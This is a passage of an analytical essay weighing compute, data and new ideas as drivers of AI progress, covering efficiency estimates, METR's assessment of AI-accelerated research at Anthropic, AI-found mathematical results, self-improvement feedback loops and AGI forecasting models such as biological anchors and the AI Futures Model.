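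Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval about 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7 times a year. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better methods were equivalent to 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. Comparing the logarithms of these two gains attributes 58% of the progress to compute. Ho and colleagues also calculated Shapley values, which average the improvement from each factor over every order in which the factors could be added. By that measure, scaling compute and data produced 60% to 95% of the improvement in predicting text, and better methods produced 5% to 40%.

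They acknowledge several weaknesses. They did not observe a gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000, anywhere in their data. Developers tended to introduce new methods and larger models together, which makes the effects hard to separate. The formula also can't distinguish better methods from better training text. Ho (2026) later wrote in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that his earlier work treated every developer as equally skilled at any given date, and that correcting this might lower the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. He calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

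### Which ideas made the difference?

If better methods were worth thousands of times more compute, it should be possible to name them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the gain from all the changes together was only 7.9-fold, because some improvements do the same job. Even with generous allowances for untested methods, the total stayed below 100-fold.

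Their explanation for the missing factor of several hundred is that some methods help more as models grow. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before 2017, at a range of sizes. At a fairly high error, the transformer needed about one-eighth of the LSTM's compute, and at a lower error only one twenty-ninth. One can see why from the scaling formula. If the LSTM's error falls in proportion to C^−p and the transformer's in proportion to C^−q, with q larger than p, then the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to

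C^(1 − p/q)

If p were three-quarters of q, for example, each ten-thousandfold increase in compute would make the transformer's advantage ten times larger without any new invention.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 compute budgets, where switching from LSTMs to transformers was worth a 352-fold increase in compute. Another factor of 3.7 came from a correction in 2022, after researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text. All the improvements that work equally well at any size together contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, and the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the logarithm of that total.

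If this is right, progress in methods came mainly from one invention and one correction, and companies got most of the benefit by building larger models. At small scales, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, more slowly than chips did. But the largest experiments on LSTMs were about 100,000 times smaller than the budgets to which Gundlach and colleagues apply the results, so a small error in the slope would change the answer a lot. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as they have tuned transformers. The experiments leave out training data and everything invented after 2023, including reasoning models.

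### Data is hard to classify

Training data may explain much of what remains. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported a direct test, in which small models were trained on combinations of each year's publicly known training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data helped as much as 12 times more compute would have, and newer methods as much as 3.7 times more. The 2019 collection held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, whereas the 2025 one came from a far larger part of the web, and its makers had trained a program to choose the most useful pages.

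It isn't obvious whether better data counts as spending or as an idea. Somebody had to think of training a program to choose good pages, but companies also buy data by paying thousands of specialists to write examples. Ho notes that Surge AI, which sells such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. The podcast's experiment covered only public web text, so it tested filtering but not purchased data. The result may also be weaker for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text that would take up too much of a small model's.

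### How far the estimates differ

Later estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from less than twofold to sixtyfold, mainly because they measure different things. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* holds data and model size fixed and finds a 1.6-fold gain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running models instead of training them, and gets about 3 after removing the effects of competition and cheaper chips. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, with most emphasis on the cost of running models, and gets about 2.5. Ho's own guess in 2026 was 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He included the later stages of training, for which public data is very poor.

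The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. It tracks the least compute that any developer has used to match an ability that models already had. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's output. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from for about 3% of the training compute.

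The last column of the table shows, for each estimate, the share of progress that would come from compute if compute grew fourfold a year. These shares are only illustrative, because the estimates cover different periods and kinds of compute.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Public methods and web text, small models | 1.57× | 75% |
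| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Methods only, at fixed data and size | 1.6× | 75% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training methods, compared with an LSTM | 2.1× | 65% |
| Tadepalli | Four estimates pooled | 2.5× | 60% |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, including better data | 2.7× | 58% |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model | 3× | 56% |
| Ho | All stages of training | 10× | 38% |
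| MIRI | Matching an existing ability | 60× | 25% |

The most relevant models for the date of AGI are the best ones of their time, and compute has contributed most to their progress. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The compute behind the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold in that time, while industry-wide methods improved only 7.5-fold. Compute explained 77% of the top model's performance at the start and 88% at the end. Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and some companies' private methods made their compute up to 61 times more productive than that of small developers.

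The period that study covered ended just as reasoning models were spreading. Ho points out that models' abilities kept improving over the following year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that the 88% figure may not apply to later progress.

### Why no single split can settle the question

The answer depends on the starting point. Ho and colleagues calculated the split for several pairs of models. Larger models and more data produced 59% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, and 93% between an early 2018 transformer and GPT-3 in 2021. A comparison that starts just after an invention leaves out the invention's contribution, so scaling accounts for nearly all the improvement.

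The choice of comparison can matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains larger transformers every year, all with an efficient design called a mixture of experts. The company's methods improve by 63% a year when its models are compared with LSTMs, but when the same models are compared with ordinary transformers, the methods are always twice as efficient and never improve.

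Inventions also deserve some of the credit for gains from compute, because some of that compute would have been unusable without them. As models grow, training runs become unstable and chips run out of memory. The podcast's experimenters think that research on model design since 2019 has mainly helped by removing such obstacles, a benefit that hardly shows up in measurements of efficiency in small models. Sutskever (of AlexNet) divides the history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). This division reasonably describes how researchers spent their time, but what companies scaled after 2020 had been discovered during the age of research.

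Some of the credit given to ideas also belongs to spending, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports that three improvements that work at any size were together equivalent to 3.5 times more compute in a small model. The largest advances were equivalent to 10 to 50 times more compute, but showed little or no benefit in small models. For example, multi-query attention saves memory, but when it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it on models too small to run short of memory, so its value was easy to miss. Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that methods kept improving although few groups could afford the largest runs. Josephson answered that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of the best chips.

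Barnett's evidence partly supports each of them. He listed 36 innovations that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each from the paper that introduced it. Among the 27 that needed more than a negligible amount, compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, faster than computing became cheaper. Yet about half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The estimates mostly omit failed experiments, which papers seldom report, and the larger-scale tests that many of the innovations needed before anyone relied on them.

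Most studies of efficiency count only the compute used in a model's final training run, which can be a small share of what a company spends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this partly to market pressure, because a larger run would have taken longer. If only final runs are counted, all of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.5 is credited to better methods. But OpenAI developed those methods with its research compute budget, which was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025.

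One can even attribute all of the progress to compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in methods itself depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments, and estimates on that basis that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the usual figures. Under that assumption, halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of METR's time horizons. But one could also use the same figures to attribute most of the progress to the idea of the transformer, on the grounds that few companies would have bought so many chips without it. The data fit both accounts, because compute and methods rose together throughout the period.

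### What researchers said was limiting them

Surveys of researchers avoid some of these problems by asking about causes directly. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, when AlexNet had only just appeared, and received 170 replies. They asked which approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by neural networks with 40%, faster hardware with 37% and large datasets with 36%. A third of respondents chose methods that were then completely unknown. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets have since brought most of the progress, but each was chosen by fewer than half of respondents. This is a reason to be careful with experts' opinions about what is missing now.

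*"The Main Resource is the Human"*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is based on a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. They ranked talent above compute, both as a cause of their past successes and as a use for extra money. But most of them didn't work on the largest language models, and what limits a university group with a few dozen chips tells us little about what limits a company planning a billion-dollar training run. The survey also came before the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT.

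In the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents considered how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade with only half as much researcher effort, funding, work on datasets, progress in algorithms or decline in the cost of computing. They thought the change in computing costs would have slowed progress most, though the median answers for the five inputs were fairly similar. But halving one input isn't equivalent to halving another. When AI Impacts asked about computing costs in 2016, it told respondents to imagine a fall by a factor of 5 instead of the actual 20, or about half as far on a logarithmic scale. Computing would then have been four times as expensive as it really was, which is a larger cut than losing half the researchers' effort. Computing may therefore have come first in 2023 partly because of how the question defined "half".

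## Can money buy the missing ideas?

Past advances in AI needed both ideas and computing power, and firms already know how to buy computing power. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, firms can pay for more people to look for it, or for AI that does research.

### Paying more researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much growth American research produces. They treat growth as a product:

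growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity is falling almost everywhere, so it takes more and more researchers to keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at first. Productivity in chip research fell by about 6.8% a year, which halves it every decade. It fell by about 5% a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in research on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. In the economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the growth rate has fallen by nearly half, so research productivity is down by a factor of 41.

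Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen across the whole economy, as it had in individual fields such as chips. They looked at the whole economy partly to test whether new fields, such as gene editing, offset the growing difficulty of older ones, since that benefit should appear in the total. Their result is some evidence against expecting a new kind of AI to make AI research easier again, although we can infer little about any one field from an average over the economy.

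Research spending can still produce rapid progress when research productivity is falling. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 6.8%, so density doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort. AI research seems to give a lower return. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the efficiency of AI methods and the research effort spent improving them have both roughly tripled each year, so efficiency has doubled about once for each doubling of effort. The paper uses an efficiency estimate from 2024, and one of the later estimates would give a higher return.

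Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises output by a fixed percentage, so they measure a steady stream of improvements rather than the wait for one particular discovery. More money can still shorten that wait on average by making the discovery more likely each year, but it can't fix the date. If the necessary kind of discovery comes once a decade, as in the earlier example, the median wait is 7 years. If firms double their research effort and that doubles the rate, the median falls to 3.5 years. If much of the extra effort duplicates existing work and the rate rises by only 41%, the median falls to about 5 years, and the chance of waiting more than ten years is still 24%.

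### Backing unorthodox laboratories

Some investors have paid for approaches that the largest companies neglect. LeCun's company, which builds world models, reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round in 2026. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion although it had no product. The two sums together are less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and a little over 1% of what the large technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025.

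Even so, $4 billion may be plenty for finding an idea. AlexNet and the transformer both took very little computing power to test. If the next important idea takes as little to test, more money would mostly help these laboratories scale it up. They may instead lack variety, since two well-funded companies can each pursue only a few approaches, and both founders made their names in deep learning.

Investors also have reason to spend less on a discovery than it is worth to the world, because rivals can copy it. OpenAI built ChatGPT on Google's transformer, and DeepSeek soon copied OpenAI's move to reasoning models. A company can keep an idea secret, but then researchers elsewhere can't build on it.

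### Did the rush to LLMs delay AGI?

Afifi-Sabet quotes François Chollet's claim, from a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Chollet argued that OpenAI had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that excitement over LLMs had drawn people and money away from everything else.

An estimate of ten years looks too high. If all work on the missing idea had stopped when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and resumed four years later where it left off, AGI would be four years late. If LLMs had drawn away three-quarters of that work, the delay would be about three years, or less if the remaining quarter went to the most promising projects. Counting from GPT-3 in 2020 gives at most six years. The delay could reach ten years only if the diversion continues for years or did lasting damage, for example because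 a generation of students learned only about LLMs.

Work on other approaches has continued. LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022, and investors have since funded his effort to build it. The field has also grown so much that the number of people working on alternatives could have held steady even as their share fell.

Chollet's argument about secrecy is better supported. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in 2026, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, saying it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

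His estimate also leaves out what investment in LLMs has produced. If AGI needs a new method, whoever finds it can now train it in data centres that LLM companies built and use LLMs to write code for experiments. If the field moved twice as fast as a result, it would make up five lost years in five years. METR estimates a speedup of about that size at Anthropic, but that estimate is for progress on LLMs, and nobody has published a comparable figure for the alternatives.

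### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate is about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and covers only well-specified tasks.

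The answer depends partly on which models are compared. With models from every developer, the acceleration is only 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is much harder to defend when internal models are included.

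METR judged, rather than measured, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues translate the 80% into progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Anthropic redacted evidence that includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see how METR got from the scores to a factor of 2, but not how it got to 80%.

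Readers have reasons to be suspicious of such a report. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors might pay more for a company whose products improve themselves. He also writes that Anthropic commissioned the report. METR says it took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

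I think the conflict of interest matters less than the redactions. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People who wanted to flatter Anthropic would probably have started with higher expectations. But a team with no motive to exaggerate can still misread data, and because of the redactions, outsiders can't check whether it did.

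### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Researchers improve methods, and methods are only one source of progress, because training compute grows as well. Suppose that methods add a to the growth of effective compute each year and computing power adds c, both measured in logarithms. To double the total while c stays the same, methods must improve faster by a factor of

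(2(a + c) − c) / a = 2 + c/a

In the earlier example, compute grew fourfold a year and methods improved threefold, which gives a factor of 3.3. Cotra estimates this factor at 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that progress in methods is proportional to the square root of their product. If only labour increases, speeding up progress by 2 to 3 times therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Bloom and colleagues found that ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

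Both numbers are uncertain. Cotra's depends on the equal weights, and the other relies on people's assessments of their own productivity, which they judge poorly. Code output is also an unreliable measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

If Cotra is roughly right, though, paying for AI has sped up research more than hiring could have. A team of ten doesn't do ten times as much useful work as one person, because its members have to coordinate and often wait for one another. Cotra compares the effect of AI to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people. The companies evidently see the value, as Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026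 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The acceleration may not extend to the kind of research that would produce a new learning method. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of network. They show how this could produce a temporary spurt. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and no amount of further improvement to it can cut the total by more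 than half.

### Have AI systems had new ideas?

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced several results in mathematics and computer science that experts had sought for decades, with widely varying amounts of human help.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him describing how he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. A specialist therefore chose the problem and steered much of the work.

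People did less in the case of 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one sets n variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Computer scientists had built many results on the assumption that any method must take exponentially long. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted that assumption. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the new method with no human input.

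In the third example, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method in November for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that AI generated all the main ideas. Their own work was to check, simplify and explain them.

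These results are hard to describe as mere recombination, unless that term also covers most human mathematics. The 3-SAT result is particularly strong evidence, because the model found something that much of the field had assumed did not exist. The 3-SAT and network results are also algorithms, as is any learning method.

But in all three cases people had stated the problem long before, and anyone could tell what would count as a solution. Nobody has stated the problem of general intelligence that precisely. A researcher who sets an AI to work on continual learning, for example, first has to decide what continual learning is, while a mathematician who set one to work on the Riemann hypothesis already knew that it was important and that a proof would settle it.

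### Can anyone check a new learning method?

A model can practise on proofs because a computer can check them line by line, but finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take years.

A learning method lies somewhere between the two. Nobody can prove that a method will lead to AGI, but a developer can try it and count how many examples it needs. If a suitable chip rents for $2.50 an hour, repeating the transformer paper's experiments would take about 11 hours and cost less than $30. LeCun's $1 billion would pay for more than 30 million trials of that size. With AI proposing the ideas and writing the code, a company could search far more widely than any group of people ever has.

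A small trial can reject a good idea, as happened with multi-query attention. Neural networks looked like a modest success for two decades until chips became fast enough. A trial can also fail because of poor settings, and the result doesn't show whether the idea or the settings were at fault, whereas a proof checker points to the faulty line. Some abilities also take a long time to test. If the missing ability is learning that builds on itself for years, a ten-minute experiment can't detect it.

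An automated search would probably find a missing idea that shows some benefit at small scale, as the transformer did. If an idea helps only at great scale or after a long time, somebody has to judge that it deserves an expensive trial before there is much evidence for it.

Models have been weakest at that kind of judgement, but they are improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions that people and models made during AI research. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with half the time for Claude models from 2025. However, choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project, and Anthropic was testing its own product. In one outside study, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's, but another found that models were weak at both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

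### Could current systems invent their successors?

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues reports the argument that current AI systems may be unable to invent the designs that would replace them. If so, a company could buy unlimited research from these systems and get only better versions of what it already has. Cunningham and colleagues consider a milder form of this plausible, in which AI systems doing research keep raising benchmark scores but rarely find the major advances that would let models learn efficiently in new surroundings.

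The proofs partly answer the argument by ruling out its strongest form, that AI can't produce any deep new idea. A better answer is that people can help AI invent its successor, supplying the insight while AI writes the code, runs the experiments and eliminates the failures. How much this helps depends on the share of the time that human insight takes up, by the same rule that Gwern applied to tools and agents. If insight takes up a quarter of the time between discoveries and AI makes the rest almost instant, discoveries come four times as often. At the invented rate of one a decade, the median wait for two discoveries would fall from 17 years to about 4. If insight takes up nine-tenths of the time, the wait would fall only to about 15 years.

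Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The history of neural networks suggests that experiments used to be a large part of the delay, because researchers had much of the design by 1989 but had to wait for data and fast chips. AI can't shorten that kind of delay much by writing code faster. Byrnes, who thinks neuroscientists have yet to work out how the cortex learns, would presumably say insight is the larger part.

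Cunningham and colleagues mention another way around the problem. A system optimized only for test scores might find a method that learns from far fewer examples and can update a model's weights while the model is in use. That would be close to what the sceptics say is missing. A company wouldn't need to know it was looking for a breakthrough, provided its tests rewarded one.

### Naam's case against runaway self-improvement

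Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but doubts that this will lead to runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that ideas become harder to find as progress continues, so companies need exponentially more resources to keep the same pace. They may even need better AI to avoid slowing down. He still expects very rapid progress, and says that he could be wrong.

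His chart of the loop's strength links to a model from the Elasticity Institute, where Cunningham and colleagues work. Their own calculation shows what the claim involves. Progress sustains its own acceleration, with no growth in staff or computing power, if

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They estimate the first term at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by more than about 15%.

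To see how close Anthropic was, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which its engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. That gain had built up over 16 points, or about 9% a point. The loop was therefore a little over half as strong as it needed to be, even using the fourfold figure, which they consider too high. The same model would give Naam's gap of 5 to 10 times if AI had made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey in early 2026, so Naam's figure was not unreasonable when he published it that September.

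The best reply to Naam is METR's estimate for Anthropic, which appeared six weeks later. Naam says in a heading that there are no signs of acceleration, and METR found one. Davidson works through what the estimate implies for each part of the loop. More capable models seem to add much more research labour than he had thought, and research effort seems to produce somewhat more progress. He still thinks a shortage of compute could cap the pace of research at several times today's, and he concludes that the loop "could still go either way".

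The average of 9% also hides a trend. Early gains in capability barely helped research, but recent ones have helped a lot, so the latest point may be worth more than 15%. Tadepalli ran a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain quantity, and the loop became self-sustaining in 49% of the draws, which leaves the question almost entirely open. METR's result doesn't refute Naam either, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were still growing, and a self-sustaining loop has to accelerate without that growth.

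*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) partly supports Naam. It studies how long each loop takes, from one generation of AI to the next. If every generation takes six months and is ten times better than the last, AI is 10,000 times better after two years. It can become infinitely better in a finite time only if the time between generations shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training runs and experiments take time whoever designs them, so runaway growth in this strict sense is harder to reach than recent economic models imply. Ord adds that growth can be faster than exponential without running away.

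If AGI needs only one or two more ideas, however, its date doesn't depend on an explosion. A loop too weak to sustain itself still amplifies progress that comes from elsewhere. Suppose that each improvement leads to another r times as large, and so on. The total is then 1/(1 − r) times the original improvement. If Naam is right that the loop has between a tenth and a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, it adds 11% to 25% to whatever progress people and new data centres achieve. With Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop more than doubles that progress. The calculation treats all improvements as alike, though, and a loop that produces only faster code and higher test scores could double those gains without bringing a new learning method any closer.

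## How do forecasting models treat spending and ideas?

Most models for forecasting the date of AGI measure all improvements in effective compute. They estimate how much AGI needs and find the year in which developers will have that much. Spending counts because it buys compute, and an idea counts only for the compute it saves. Compute can't replace a conceptual breakthrough, so forecasters usually account for one separately, by setting aside some probability for it or adjusting the model's result by hand.

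### Three earlier models

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that people usually call "biological anchors". She asked when somebody could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The answer is the first year t in which

spending(t) × operations per dollar(t) × efficiency(t) ≥ R

where R is the number of operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew R, so Cotra estimated it from biology. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for 30 years performs about 10^24 in all, and she put the total for every nervous system in evolutionary history at about 10^41. Four other comparisons fell between these two. After she had weighted all six, her median date was in the early 2050s.

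In this formula, an idea that cuts R by some factor brings the date forward as much as multiplying spending by the same factor. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, a factor of 1,000 brings the date forward by 2.8 years. The steady rate of smaller improvements matters more over a long period. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years, whereas Ho and colleagues later estimated a halving time of 8.4 months for language models. Over a decade, halving every two and a half years gives a 16-fold gain, while halving every 8.4 months gives a gain of about 20,000-fold.

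If AGI needs an idea that compute can't replace, R is infinite until somebody finds that idea. Cotra allowed for this only by reserving 10% of her probability for the case in which none of her comparisons held.

Her colleague Tom Davidson took nearly the opposite approach in 2021, in a report on "semi-informative priors". He asked what one could say about AGI's date while knowing almost nothing about how AI works. He treated every year since 1956, when the field held its founding workshop, as a trial that might have produced AGI. If the first trial has a chance p of success, then after n failures the chance for the next year is

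1 / (1/p + n)

Davidson used the record of other ambitious research goals to estimate that AGI had about a 1 in 300 chance of being developed in the first year of research. After 64 years without success, the yearly chance fell to 1 in 364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

This formula comes closer than the other models to the view that nobody can schedule the discovery. If each trial is a calendar year, spending makes no difference to the forecast. But Davidson also defined trials by research effort and by compute, so that more spending means more trials. If doubling the effort meant two trials a year, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be about 8%. The formula's weakness is that its only evidence is that AGI has not yet arrived, so a year in which AI helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis counts the same as a year in which nothing works.

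In 2023 Davidson published a takeoff model that again used effective compute but added a model of the economy. It includes the incentive argument, because companies invest more as AI becomes able to do more valuable work. AI also takes over some of the research that improves chips and methods. Davidson's central guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive work would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do a fifth of it. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, developers would cross that gap in 3.7 years even without AI's help. Someone who thinks the last tasks need a new idea can widen the gap, but this only postpones AGI, because the model assumes that enough compute will cross any gap even if nobody has the idea.

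### Ideas as research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) divides AI progress into stages. AI first automates coding and then "research taste", the judgement to choose experiments worth running. After that, AI that surpasses people at both improves AI further. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A later one is the Superhuman AI Researcher, good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

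Research taste is the closest thing in this model to having ideas. In August 2026, Eli Lifland's median guess was that the best researchers have four times as much of it as the median researcher, meaning that the experiments they choose produce four times as much progress. The model extends this pattern beyond the human range. An AI three times as far above the median as those researchers would have 4³, or 64, times the median researcher's taste. Nobody has worked with a researcher that good, so no data can confirm the extension. There is some evidence about the human range. Brendan Halstead, one of Lifland's co-authors, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research that put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at research taste, on tasks with checkable answers.

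In the model, improvements in AI's research taste only make efficiency rise faster. The model cannot represent a delay caused by one missing discovery. It would have to count a method of continual learning, for example, among the ordinary improvements in efficiency.

The first version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs. A forecaster chose the horizon such an AI would have, largely by judgement, and extrapolated the trend until it reached that horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years of work to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median estimate at the time was that horizons double every four months, so this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Together with faster measured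 growth, it moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Whether each doubling of the horizon comes faster than the last matters far more. Thomas Kwa found that the setting for this could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to fix its value, and in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) he does without them. His model has 8 parameters instead of 33, and its main equation is

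dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of methods, L is human research labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As effective compute, C × S, grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve. People then concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the same staff get more done. The constants α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Spending enters through L and C, which together produce ideas.

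Kwa's median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. The result depends most on β and on how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. He uses a very wide range for the compute requirement. Going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Along the same curves, going from 50% to 99% takes between 1,000 and 240 million times as much.

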